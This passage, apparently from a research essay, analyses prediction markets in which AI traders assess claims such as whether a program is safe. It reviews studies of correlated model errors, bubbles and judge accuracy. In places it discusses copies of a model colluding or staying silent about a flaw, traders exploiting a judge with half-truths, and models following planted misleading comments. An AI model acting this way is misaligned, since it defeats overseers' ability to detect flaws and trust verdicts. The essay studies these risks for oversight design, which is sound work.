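The simulation also leaves out much of what would deter traders from a long wait. The two-year wait existed only in the prompt, so no news arrived, nobody needed cash halfway through, and no other market competed for the money. Maresca had also removed the most cautious traders after pilot runs because they rarely took part. Most importantly, all ten traders had free evidence of similar quality, so a small amount of money was enough to bring the price close to the truth. In an oversight market, only one trader in ten may have the evidence, after paying to find it. The drop in participation from 75% of wealth to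 17% is therefore more worrying than the small loss of accuracy. Maresca also notes that thin markets are easier to manipulate.

### What an AI trader gives up by waiting

An AI trader has no savings account, so the return r must come from another use of its stake. If its points are useless outside one market, r is zero, the no-trade range disappears, and even a ten-year wait does no harm.

More often, several markets will compete for one budget. A week before the 2024 US presidential election, the contract on Kamala Harris winning Kentucky cost about 0.3 cents. By election day it cost about 1.5 cents, although a well-known forecasting model put her chance at 0.1%. *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?* explains that traders who had bet against her were selling to get cash for other election bets. The market was already distorted in June, when Polymarket put the Democrats' chance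 in Kentucky at 6.5% and the real figure was probably nearer 1%. Betting against them would have earned a fairly safe 16% a year, but traders preferred to keep their cash for other bets.

Page and Clemen make a similar point about skilled traders, who give up more than 10% by waiting if they could instead make five quick trades at 2% each. Suppose an AI trader can earn 2% per round on quick questions, and a slow market prices a claim at 0.50 when the evidence supports 0.90. If the claim takes 30 rounds to settle, the trader won't buy any contracts, because 0.50 invested in quick questions would grow to about 0.91 in that time. The questions that settle quickly tend to be those that a test or a human expert can answer, so traders would move their points away from the claims for which the overseer most needs help.

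In reinforcement learning, the discount on later rewards can have the same effect, even when no other market exists. At 1% per step, a certain payoff of 1 counts as 0.37 if it is 100 steps away. Suppose training subtracts the price of a contract when the model buys it and adds the payout at settlement. With that wait, a model that assigns an outcome a probability of 0.90 buys only below 0.33 and sells only above 0.96. The same model won't buy at 0.50 if the wait is 59 steps or longer.

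Unlike a stock exchange, a developer can remedy this by charging for the contract at settlement, when it pays out. The discount then shrinks the cost and the payout equally, so the best trade still moves the price to 0.90. But the expected reward after 100 steps counts as 13.5 instead of 36.8, so the model has less reason to pay for a search now.

### Paying traders to wait

Interest on stakes can eliminate the no-trade range. If a trader buys Yes at p and earns its usual return on that stake whatever the outcome, it expects to receive q + p(e^(rt) − 1). Investing the money elsewhere would give it p·e^(rt), so it buys whenever q is greater than p, just as it would without a delay. Antweiler proposes that the market operator invest traders' cash in diversified portfolios that reflect each trader's attitude to risk. According to *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, Long Bets, a site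 where people make long-term wagers for charity, already puts stakes in a fund and adds half the growth to what the winner's charity receives.

Polymarket pays 4% a year on positions in a short list of markets, such as the 2028 presidential election, "to keep long-term pricing accurate". Kalshi pays interest more generally, and Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain contracts there cost closer to a dollar than comparable ones on Polymarket. The two platforms also differ in their users, fees and rules, so interest may not explain the difference. Within Polymarket, contracts that traders can convert before settlement also trade closer to a dollar, which is consistent with the lock-up lowering the price.

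Both platforms calculate interest on the current value of a position. In Maresca's example, a trader buys 1,000 contracts at $0.50 and the price falls to $0.25, so she earns interest on $250 although she paid $500. Interest therefore gives the least help to a trader who is right too early. An overseer could avoid this by paying interest on the original stake.

The rate also has to match what traders could earn elsewhere, which may be why Intrade's bank interest had so little effect. In an oversight market where quick questions earn 2% per round, an operator would have to return about 7.2 points for each point a model stakes for 100 rounds. The model could earn this return without any evidence by buying both Yes and No. Gebele and Matthes similarly worry that, because traders can earn Polymarket's 4% without risk by holding both sides, they may demand a higher return from every market that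 doesn't pay it.

If the market uses points, the overseer could instead give each model a separate allowance for each claim that is slow to settle, to be spent only on that claim. Betting on a slow claim would then leave a model with just as many points for other bets, but models that did well on other questions would gain no influence on this one unless the overseer gave them larger allowances. Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, has experimented with lending it to traders so that long-term bets tie up less of their balance. An oversight market could lend points in the same way, provided the lender can't demand early repayment and force models to sell after a loss.

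Another remedy is to settle part of the bet sooner. Suppose half of each contract on the program pays after an expert review at six months and the rest after two years. If traders can earn 5% elsewhere, the range of prices at which a trader with a belief of 0.90 won't trade shrinks from between 0.81 and 0.91 to between 0.85 and 0.91. This helps only if the early review is reliable. If the reviewers tend to miss a certain kind of flaw, half of each contract will reward traders for predicting what the reviewers miss.

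Settling early on the market price would be worse, because traders can move the price themselves. In February 2026, Polymarket ran a second market on whether the price of "Jesus returns before 2027" would exceed 5 cents during a particular hour. The betting news site InGame reported that the price had hovered around 2.5 cents, then rose to 4.7 after the second market appeared. Gizmodo reported lawyer Ted Frank's explanation that people were pushing up the price in the first market to win their bets in the second. They failed, but the price in the first market had nearly doubled without any news about its subject.

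### A biased price and an empty market

If traders have acted on their evidence but stopped early because of the wait, an overseer can often correct the bias. A price that rose from 0.50 and stopped at 0.81, with a discount factor of 0.905, implies a belief of 0.81/0.905, or about 0.90. The overseer needs to know which way the price was moving. If it had fallen from 0.99 and stopped at 0.91, the same division would give a probability slightly above 1. The overseer would have to divide the price of No, 0.09, by the discount factor, which implies about a 10% chance that the claim is false.

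The discount factor changes with what else traders could do with their stakes, as the Kentucky contract showed, so the overseer has to keep measuring it. One way is to sell a contract that is certain to pay 1 on the date the other claims settle. *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?* suggests such a market, called "This Market Will Resolve No At The End Of 2025", whose price would depend only on how much traders wanted their cash. If the contract sold for 0.905, the overseer could use that figure to correct the prices of the other claims.

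Correcting the price for the delay doesn't work if the delay has kept everyone from trading. Suppose a contract certain to pay 1 at settlement costs only 0.55 today, and the claim about the program is still at its opening price of 0.50. At that discount, no trader whose belief lies between 0.09 and 0.91 has a reason to trade. An automated market maker would therefore keep posting 0.50 whether nobody had looked at the code or all ten models had found the evidence for 0.90.

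The overseer could at least tell from the number of contracts sold that the price came from the operator and not from the traders. The overseer could also ask the models for their probabilities. Maresca's traders reported a probability in every round, and in the two-year markets without interest their average report differed from the last price by 2.3 points, compared with 1.6 in the four-day markets. But a model that only reports a probability gains nothing from being right unless the overseer scores the report at settlement, and then the reward comes as late as the payout would have.

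## When the traders are language models that share errors

In every failure described so far, some trader knows, or could find out, that the price is wrong. If all the models misread the evidence in the same way, there is no such trader, and the sixth premise, that the other traders do not share the error, is false. An overseer who asks ten models for their probabilities and also reads the price may then get the same wrong answer from all of them.

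### A mistake with no visible profit

Suppose the evidence supports a 0.90 probability that the program is safe, but ten copies of one model misread the same function and believe the probability is 0.10. The first copy to trade spends 160.9 on No contracts and moves the price from 0.50 to 0.10. It expects to gain 36.8, but if 0.90 is right, it will lose 139.0 on average. The other nine copies agree with the new price, so they don't trade. A trader who had read the function correctly could then expect to earn 175.8 by moving the price to 0.90, nearly five times the gain the first copy expected.

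The remedies for the earlier problems don't help here. If searching takes less effort, the copies reread the function and make the same mistake. If they get more points, or interest on their stakes, they still have no reason to trade. The first copy will probably lose its 160.9 at settlement, but another copy can make the same trade on the next program. The overseer sees a price that moved once and stayed put, as it would on an easy question.

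One dissenter may not be enough to correct a shared error. If the price is the average of traders' beliefs weighted by stake, and all stakes are equal, nine traders who believe 0.10 and one who believes 0.90 produce a price of 0.18. The dissenter may also abandon its correct view if it treats the other nine beliefs as independent.

### How much ten traders are worth

Traders' errors rarely coincide completely. To model partial overlap, suppose that ten traders are each right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and that the price settles on the majority's answer, with a coin toss for ties. With probability ρ, all ten give the same answer, and otherwise each answers independently. The correlation between any two traders' errors is then ρ.

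| Correlation of errors | Market is right | All ten are wrong | Effective number of traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.0006% | 10 |
| 0.40 | 82% | 12% | 2.2 |
| 0.70 | 76% | 21% | 1.4 |
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 1 |

The last column is the number of independent traders whose average error would vary as much as the average error of these ten. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, split the variance of the average of N traders' errors into two parts:

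(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Here σ² is the variance of one trader's error. Adding traders shrinks the first part but leaves the second unchanged. Dividing σ² by the sum gives the effective number of independent traders, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), which cannot exceed 1/ρ. If the correlation between errors is 0.70, a million traders are equivalent to 1.43 independent ones.

Agreement also becomes weaker evidence. If true and false answers are equally likely beforehand and ten independent traders all agree, the odds that they are right are about 4,800 to 1. With a correlation of 0.70, the odds are 2.4 to 1, hardly better than the 2.3 to 1 from a single trader. Real errors overlap in a less all-or-nothing way than this model assumes, so unanimity is usually somewhat stronger evidence than the 2.4 to 1 odds suggest.

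### How far models' errors overlap

The 0.70 comes from an experiment in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, in which ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, each started with $100 and traded under the logarithmic rule. Each question came from TruthfulQA and offered one correct and one incorrect answer. The copies traded three times per question and carried their winnings across 50 questions. A copy bought an answer only if its confidence in that answer exceeded the price, and it staked a share of its wealth equal to the difference.

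The market was right 67.6% of the time, while one copy answering alone was right 70.2% of the time. The difference is within the margin of error, but the market clearly produced no large gain. Accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% with 5 to 40 traders. Watching the same price probably explains only a little of the overlap, because copies that answered separately still had a correlation of 0.59.

Much of the correlation between copies seems to come from preference optimization, a training stage that makes a model more likely to give the kind of answer people prefer. Tulu 3 is a family of models whose developer publishes versions from before and after this stage. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. In the 70-billion-parameter version, it raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75 and accuracy from 68% to 78%. Under the all-or-nothing model above,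 all copies of the 70-billion-parameter version would be wrong on about 15% of questions before the stage and 16% after it. The higher accuracy of each copy would therefore not reduce how often the market lacks a trader with the right answer.

TruthfulQA's focus on common misconceptions may exaggerate the overlap, but different models also share errors on other tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of models and found that when both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Agreement was higher between more accurate models, and only about two percentage points higher between models from the same company.

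Models can be confident in these shared mistakes, which matters in a market because confident traders stake more. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) gave GPT-4.1 and three Claude models 46 graduate-level science questions, and all four got six of them wrong. GPT-4.1 and the Claude models also tended to be confident when they chose the same wrong option, although the sample was too small to establish how far this agreement exceeded chance.

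Some wrong options attract almost every model, however it was trained. To help identify why two models make the same errors, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares their agreement with what other models' answers to the same question would predict. For an overseer relying on the market price, however, shared errors are equally damaging whether they come from a tempting wrong option or shared training data.

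### Better models, more similar mistakes

Ross and colleagues looked for the same pattern in trading decisions. They gave seven models 64 scenarios with different prices, values, trends and analysts' opinions. For each model, they removed the part of its trades that responded to the gap between price and value, and measured how similar the remainders were across models. The remainders were more alike between more capable models, while sharing a provider made no significant difference. Averaging the remainders over any number of models would still have left about half of a single model's variance.

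That result comes from 21 pairs drawn from only seven models, so the pairs are not independent observations. The remainder also includes sensible responses to a trend, so not all of it is a mistake. Still, the result agrees with the finding that more accurate models share more of their wrong answers.

Ross and colleagues conclude that better models can make a market riskier. For oversight, the effect depends on whether errors become rarer faster than they become more correlated. Suppose one generation of traders is wrong on 30% of questions with a correlation of 0.40, and the next is wrong on 5% with a correlation of 0.80. In the all-or-nothing model, the share of questions on which everyone is wrong falls from 12% to 4%. But when any given trader in the new generation is wrong, there is an 80% chance that all the others are too, compared with 40% before. The overseer therefore gets fewer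 wrong prices, but is less likely to see traders disagree when a price is wrong.

### Bubbles in one laboratory and not in another

Economists have long used a simple game to study price bubbles. Each trader starts with four shares and 100 units of cash. Cash earns 5% a period, and a share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0, averaging 0.7. At the end, the operator buys back every share for 14. Since 14 in cash would also earn 0.7 a period, a share is worth 14 throughout.

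*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) ran this game for 30 periods with 20 copies of one model at a time. Prices were typically within 0.7 of the correct value with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and within 0.9 with GPT-4o. GPT-3.5, the worst of the six models, was typically off by 5.1. The average price in 19 markets with human traders was off by about 21. When four copies of each model traded together, two of the three markets stayed near the correct value of 14, and the third formed a smaller bubble than is typical of human markets.

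In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) used a similar game with 20 periods and fourteen models. On average, prices rose above 14 and then fell back. The typical error ranged from almost nothing with DeepSeek V3 to more than 10 with GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was off by 4.3 and GPT-4o by 5.3, about six times as much as in the earlier study.

Neither study shows which of the differences between them caused this, but Ouyang and Sui found that the wording of the traders' instructions affects prices. Telling every trader to chase trends raised the average price from about 17 to 22, and telling them to concentrate on the share's value lowered it to about 15. Because the twenty traders are copies of the same model, a phrase that biases one biases them all in the same direction, whereas people might each interpret it differently.

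The instructions stated that the correct value was exactly 14, so ignorance of it can't explain these bubbles. During bubbles, the models more often wrote plans to buy overpriced shares and resell them, much as hedge funds did in 1999. The rules also banned short selling, so a sceptic could only sell shares it already owned. An oversight market would remove both causes if traders could bet against any claim and had to hold their contracts until settlement.

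### When the price rewards agreement

Another experiment pays models for predicting the price, whatever the asset is worth. In Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, six models forecast the next price of an asset for 50 periods. The price itself depends on their forecasts:

price = (average forecast + 3)/1.05

The asset pays a dividend of 3 and the interest rate is 5%, so its correct value is 60. If all six models forecast 60, the price is also 60. Each model earns up to 1,300 per period, with less for larger errors and nothing if its forecast misses the price by more than 7. If all six keep forecasting 80, the price is 79.0 and each earns 1,276, even though the forecast is a third above the correct value. If one model switches to 60, the price drops to 75.9, and that model earns nothing while the other five still earn 848 each.

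Five of the fifteen models formed bubbles when they traded only with copies of themselves, with prices more than five times the correct value for at least three periods. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini, OLMO-Think and Qwen3-14B formed bubbles in every run, and Qwen3-32B in 40% of runs. Humans had formed them in five of six markets. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at or very near the correct value of 60. The other seven models also avoided bubbles, but most of their forecasts were biased.

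Saxena and colleagues then put six different models in the same market, only two of which had formed bubbles on their own. Bubbles appeared in about half of 50 runs. To see why the other models joined in, they put one Gemini 3 Flash among five copies of Qwen3-14B. Gemini first forecast 60, then began predicting the other models' forecasts. It earned an average of 536 per period, against 388 for the Qwen copies, and its presence made the price swings sharper.

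Gemini 3 Flash calculated the correct value easily but abandoned it because the game rewarded doing so. A trader in an oversight market would do the same if its reward depended on the next price. Henning's traders could also profit from resale, but they received 14 for every share they still held at the end, which gave them a reason to consider the correct value. This difference in rewards probably explains part of the disagreement between the studies, but it can't explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so much worse in Ouyang and Sui's version of Henning's game.

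### Twenty-two traders waiting for a better offer

In a double auction, buyers and sellers both post offers, and a trade happens when a buyer's offer meets a seller's. In 1962, Vernon Smith showed that people trading this way quickly find the price that balances supply and demand, although each knows only what the good is worth to them. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 11 buyers and 11 sellers, all copies of one model. At the balancing price of $2.00, six trades should take place in each round. The table shows the fifth and last round, averaged over ten runs for each model.

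| Traders | Number of trades | Spread of prices around $2.00 | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | 15.6% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | 11.7% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | 28.1% | 72% |
| People (Smith's experiment) | 6 | 3.5% | – |

Prices moved steadily towards equilibrium only with GPT-5.4 mini. In an earlier test, *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs* (2024), prices fluctuated around $2.00 without settling.

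The GPT-5.4 traders' shared error was more a habit than a false belief. They improved their offers a cent at a time and mostly refused to trade until the two sides' offers had almost met, by which time the round was often over. If some had been less patient, more trades would probably have gone through. The automated market maker avoids this problem because it always posts a price, so traders don't have to haggle. The result is therefore evidence against letting models trade directly with each other, but it provides little evidence about a market under Hanson's rule.

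### One false story for everyone

Shared behaviour helps keep prices accurate when the traders' information is sound. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in one share whose correct value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The traders saw a noisy estimate of this value. Some were copies of a language model and the rest traded at random. The more language models took part, the closer the price stayed to the correct value. When all the traders were language models, the average gap between the price and the correct value was 1.3 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap was smaller for models that traded more aggressively against price errors.

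Then every trader received the same eight comments in each round, all claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. A trader that believed them would value a share worth 120 at between 92 and 96, and would sell at 100 when it should buy. When only language models traded, the average gap rose to between five and seven times what random traders alone produced. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42% of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5 54% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 68%. With harmless comments, all three had always traded in the right direction.

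The test was harsh because the comments also told the traders to act on the lower estimate, and nothing in the market contradicted the comments. The result therefore partly measures obedience to instructions, and Ross and colleagues ran each condition only three times. But an oversight market may face a similar problem, because the system under examination often writes the material that the traders read. If a code comment states that an earlier function removes every dangerous character, ten models may all treat it as true. Using different model families wouldn't necessarily help, since they would all read the same comment.

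### What has changed with newer models

Bubbles seem to be the weakness most likely to fade as models improve. In Ouyang and Sui's game, the typical error fell from 10.7 with Llama 3.1 70B to 0.2 with Llama 3.3 70B, and from 7.0 with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The newest models that Saxena and colleagues tested priced the asset correctly when they traded only with each other, but they joined bubbles that other traders started.

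Other problems persisted in models from the spring of 2026. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro traded less efficiently in the double auction than the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, and the models Galanis tested in April still failed to combine their evidence in his hardest market. Developers have since released stronger models.

The figure of 0.70 for correlated errors comes from a small model released in 2024, so it isn't a reliable estimate for current models. The evidence that models' errors become more alike as they improve covers a wider range of models, but it comes from comparing them with each other and doesn't measure how a market of the strongest ones would perform.

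### Traders who know better and hold back

An error can also survive because every trader who sees it chooses not to correct it. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated speculators that learn to trade by reinforcement learning. According to Galanis's summary, the speculators collude, which weakens competition and makes the market less efficient. Informed traders normally compete to trade on what they know before someone else does, and their trades move the price. If they all trade less aggressively, the price stays wrong for longer and they share larger profits at the expense of less informed traders.

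Hanson's market scoring rule limits the incentive for colluding traders to hold back what they believe. For a given outcome, a group's combined profit from trading with the market maker depends only on where the price starts and ends, so a group that believes the probability is 0.90 expects to earn the most by moving the price to 0.90. Holding back is more profitable only if outsiders will first push the price further away. A lone trader who waits for that risks losing the opportunity to a rival, but colluding traders don't face that risk from each other.

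Copies of one model might also stay silent for reasons other than trading profit, for instance if exposing a flaw would count against another copy. The group gives up 36.8 in expected profit by staying silent, but a larger reward elsewhere could outweigh that loss. One informed trader outside the group can make their silence ineffective by trading to collect the 36.8 itself.

Overseers can't easily recognize collusion from prices. Struski and colleagues point out that researchers often treat prices above the competitive level as a sign of collusion, but their own traders missed that level just by bargaining badly.

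### Mixing models

Traders can disagree because they have different information or because they interpret the same information differently. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) represents the first case with copies of one model that are given different documents, and the second with different models that are given the same question. An overseer can try to create either kind of disagreement.

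Using different models helps somewhat. In the experiments behind the 0.70 figure, the average correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between models from different families. Ten traders with a correlation of 0.40 are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more traders can't raise that above 2.5. Giving ten copies of Llama different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, helped nearly as much. It lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy. Making some copies' answers more random lowered the correlation to 0.45 but reduced accuracy by about four percentage points.

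Ross and colleagues argue that using more providers doesn't address the main cause of the overlap. The two findings are compatible because replacing copies with different models removes the errors peculiar to one model, but once the models differ, it seems to matter little whether they come from one company or several. Gho and colleagues always paired a model with itself, so they tested market making where shared errors should be most common.

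Mixing different models doesn't reliably make prices steadier either. In Ouyang and Sui's game, a market split between DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o mini had smaller errors than one with GPT-4o mini alone, but some other pairs did about as badly as the worse model in the pair. In the forecasting game, a minority of bubble-prone models could lead the rest into a bubble.

An overseer can at least measure how much the traders' errors overlap. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* recommends that platforms monitor the effective number of traders. Measuring this requires questions with known answers, and the models' errors may overlap more on the harder questions that nobody has settled.

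### Different evidence and paid dissent

Even identical models can be useful if they have different evidence. Maresca's ten copies of GPT-5.2 each had their own sample of data, and their prices came close to the truth. An overseer could similarly give one copy the source code, another the test results, and a third a record of how the program behaved in use. This helps against errors in any one source, but not if all the copies misinterpret the evidence in the same way.

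The traders must also be able to combine what they know. Even in the second-hardest version of Galanis's markets, the median price implied a probability of only 0.73 for the correct outcome. Longer markets didn't help, and neither did letting the traders post public comments. Their comments were usually much shorter than their private reasoning and left out useful information.

Hanson's rule already rewards dissent that proves right. At a price of 0.10, a trader with evidence that the probability is 0.90 can expect to earn 175.8, while one who agrees with the price earns nothing. The market still lacks a trader who holds the correct view. A larger reward might persuade someone to look harder, but it could also pay for guesses. Suppose 0.10 is the correct price and a trader with no evidence moves it to 0.30. The trade loses 11.6 on average. Since the claim will prove true one time in ten,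 a bonus of more than 116 for successful dissent would make the guess profitable on average.

The reward is better used for training. A model trained on its trading profits after settlement gains most when it is right and the price is wrong, so it should learn to avoid the mistakes the other traders share. This works only for kinds of error that settlement exposes. The developer must also avoid replacing all ten traders with copies of the most successful one, because the copies would share whatever errors it still makes.

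## When a judge settles the bet

All the remedies so far rely on settlement to pay the traders who were right. When a judge settles the bet, the money goes to the traders who predicted the verdict. If the verdict is wrong, the seventh premise, that settlement follows the truth, is false.

### The price that leaves no profit

Suppose the program in the running example contains a flaw, so the claim "the program is safe" is false. The flaw is hard to see, and the judge will rule the program safe with probability 0.8. A Yes contract then pays 0.80 on average, so traders who can predict the judge push the price to 0.80, the only price that leaves no expected profit.

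A trader who has found the flaw can profit by trading on it only if the judge will see it too. Otherwise, with b at 100, moving the price from 0.50 down to 0.10 loses 117.0 on average, while moving it up to 0.80 earns 19.3. If showing the judge the flaw lowers the chance of a Yes verdict to 0.1, the correct trade, down to 0.10, becomes profitable.

Cheaper searches, larger stakes and faster settlement all bring the price closer to 0.80. Without limits to arbitrage, the market predicts the judge's verdict as well as anyone can, but on this claim its price is further from the truth than that of a market with no trading, where the price stays at 0.50. Selection also favours the less accurate trader. Suppose two Kelly bettors face many claims like this one, and one puts the probability at 0.10 and the other at 0.80. Each Yes verdict divides the ratio of the first bettor's wealth to the second's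 by eight, and each No verdict multiplies it by 4.5. Yes verdicts are four times as common, so the ratio tends to shrink over time.

Random errors by the judge do less harm. If the judge is right 70% of the time whatever the truth is, a claim with probability q of being true trades at 0.3 + 0.4q. An overseer who knows the judge's error rate can work backwards from a price of 0.66 to a probability of 0.90. The main drawback is a weaker incentive, since the expected profit from correcting a price of 0.50 falls from 36.8 to 5.2. If the judge instead makes predictable mistakes on certain kinds of claim, a price of 0.66 might mean a claim that is probably true or a false one that the judge tends to believe. The overseer can't tell which from the price, though the traders may know.

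### How often judges are right

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. One pair concerned whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or merely explored the idea. The judges chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The study had 507 human participants, about half of whom started with a false general belief about the topic. It also included more than 40 experiments with language models as judges.

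The table shows the percentage of correct choices. The language models in it had no instructions to hold a particular belief.

| Judge | Procedure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Several people, votes weighted by confidence | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 92.9% | 96.0% |
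| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate clearly helped people, but the results for the models were more mixed than the paper's title suggests. Debate helped GPT-5.2 and badly hurt Gemma, a small open-weight model. The changes for consultancy, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 were not statistically significant.

Carro and colleagues were mainly interested in whether debate improves a judge, but a bet depends on how often the final verdict is right. Three of the four models in the table were right more often than the people, probably because they had learned the facts in training. An overseer needs a market for questions that the judge can't answer from memory, so the human figure of 57.6%, less than eight points above chance, may be the better guide. If a judge is right that often whatever the truth is, correcting a price of 0.50 to reflect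 a probability of 0.90 earns only 0.7 on average.

An overseer could settle only the bets on which the judge is confident and void the rest. After a debate, human judges were correct 61.3% of the time overall, and 74.0% of the time when they stated a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Raising the threshold to 85 gave 75.0% accuracy but kept only about a quarter of the judgments.

Counting judges' votes helped more than letting them talk to each other. Discussion after the debate didn't make people more accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some instructed to start from a false belief, had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of three copies that didn't have to agree, a judge who disagreed with the other two gave up a right answer 26% of the time and a wrong answer 18% of the time. Panels that mixed different models showed the opposite pattern,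 although the three-judge results alone are too uncertain to establish the reversal.

These judges also had an easier task than they would in an oversight market. The debaters argued for assigned statements and had not been trained to persuade this particular judge. Traders who profit from the verdict would have an incentive to look for arguments that the judge wrongly accepts. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment in which training debaters against a weaker model as judge improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. Another weakness is that the researchers wrote the statements without having experts in each field check them.

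### A half-truth that pays better

A trader can mislead a judge without saying anything false. In *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe a buyer who gives an event a probability of 0.1. A seller has two pieces of information. The first alone would raise the buyer's probability to 0.4, while both together would raise it only to 0.2. If the buyer pays according to how useful the information seems when they read it, the seller earns more by sharing only the first piece and leaving the buyer's probability at 0.4.

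The buyer in this example wants a good logarithmic score. A buyer who has read only the half-truth and now believes 0.4 thinks that moving from 0.1 to 0.4 improves the expected score by 0.31. A buyer who has read everything and believes 0.2 thinks that moving from 0.1 to 0.2 improves it by only 0.04, so the half-truth earns about seven times as much. If the event itself settled the payment, the half-truth would lose 0.05 on average and the whole truth would earn 0.04.

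One response is to let the buyer check the information before paying for it, but a buyer who has seen the information no longer needs to buy it. An earlier proposal, the Information Bazaar, solves this by having a language model read the offers and pass on only what it buys. But the half-truth can mislead this model as easily as the buyer.

Under the recursive inspection protocol, the model that inspects an offer can request information about it from the market. A second model inspects the replies and can request information about those, and so on to a fixed depth. In the example, the first model could check with the market whether the seller left anything out, and another seller would have a reason to supply the missing half.

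Each model must also pass along the information that the deeper models bought. Suppose a buyer is choosing between raw legumes, boiled legumes and rice. One offer is a warning that legumes are toxic, and a reply to it is that boiling removes the toxins. If the model uses the reply only to assess the warning and then discards the reply, the buyer will eat rice, although boiled legumes are better.

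Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that, before seeing any offers, an ideally rational buyer would expect to do at least as well under this protocol as under any other in which decisions rest only on purchased information. The buyer can still make a worse choice than someone who had read every offer for free. The protocol also suits sellers who already have the information, whereas a model in training has to produce it, which takes resources.

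### Rewards that wait for the last word

For training, they propose a different scheme, the marginal-value mechanism, which extends Hubinger's market-making loop to decisions other than yes-or-no forecasts. Copies of one model take turns adding information, and after each addition the overseer records what the judge would now decide. Once the copies stop adding information, the judge uses all of it to estimate how much each addition improved the decision. The copy's reward for an addition is that estimate minus the cost of the information.

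Suppose one copy offers the half-truth and moves the judge from 0.1 to 0.4, and the next supplies the rest and moves the judge to 0.2. Under the final belief of 0.2, and ignoring costs, the first step lowers the expected score by 0.05 and the second raises it by 0.09. The first copy now earns a negative reward for the half-truth, whereas telling the whole story would have earned it 0.04.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show that in equilibrium the first copy offers only information that no later copy can profitably challenge, and the others stay silent. The number of copies must have no fixed limit, because a known group could collude to raise its total reward. Collusion is much harder when another copy might still join and expose it.

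They admit that this equilibrium can suppress the best answer. In their example, the judge chooses between two options, and the right one is worth 1 more than the wrong one. The first piece of information correctly favours option 1. A second piece, also cheap, makes option 0 look better. A third shows that option 1 is right, but it costs 100 to produce. No copy will spend 100 to gain 1, so the misleading second piece would go unanswered, and the first copy therefore doesn't offer the first piece. Obfuscated arguments create a similar problem.

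They hope to prove that the loss can never exceed some measure of the cost of defending the right answer, but have not done so. Even such a proof would compare the result with what the judge would think after learning everything the model knows, so a judge who would misunderstand the complete evidence would still give the wrong rewards.

### Settling on the market's own last price

An operator without a trustworthy judge could settle bets on the market's own later price. In 1936, the economist John Maynard Keynes compared investing to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and whoever comes closest to the average choice wins. A sensible competitor ignores his own taste and guesses what the others will choose, knowing that they are doing the same. The language models that joined each other's bubbles in Saxena and colleagues' forecasting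 game had much the same incentive.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, show that such a market can nevertheless reward honesty. Each trader reports a probability once, after seeing all the earlier reports. After every report, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The last report, r, then takes the place of the truth. A trader who moved the price from p to q receives:

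b × [r ln(q/p) + (1−r) ln((1−q)/(1−p))]

In the running example, a trader who moves the price from 0.50 to 0.90 earns 36.8 if the last report is also 0.90, and loses 139.0 if it is 0.10. The final k traders receive a flat fee instead.

The fee is there because a trader near the end could influence the last report. Two confident forecasts that agree score better than two uncertain ones, so he might exaggerate to make the last trader more confident. If enough traders with independent evidence report in between, their evidence outweighs the exaggeration and honesty pays best. By their formula, if each trader has one private clue that is right 70% of the time, six later traders are enough. The operator would then close the market with probability 1/20 after each report to have an average of 14 traders whose payment depends on the last report.

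The proof that honest reporting is an equilibrium depends on several conditions:

- The traders are rational, care only about expected payment, and start from the same prior beliefs. All of them know this about each other.
- Different clues lead to different beliefs, so later traders can work out what each earlier trader saw.
- Every trader's clue contains at least some minimum amount of information, and no clue is close to conclusive.
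- The clues are independent of each other once the truth is given.

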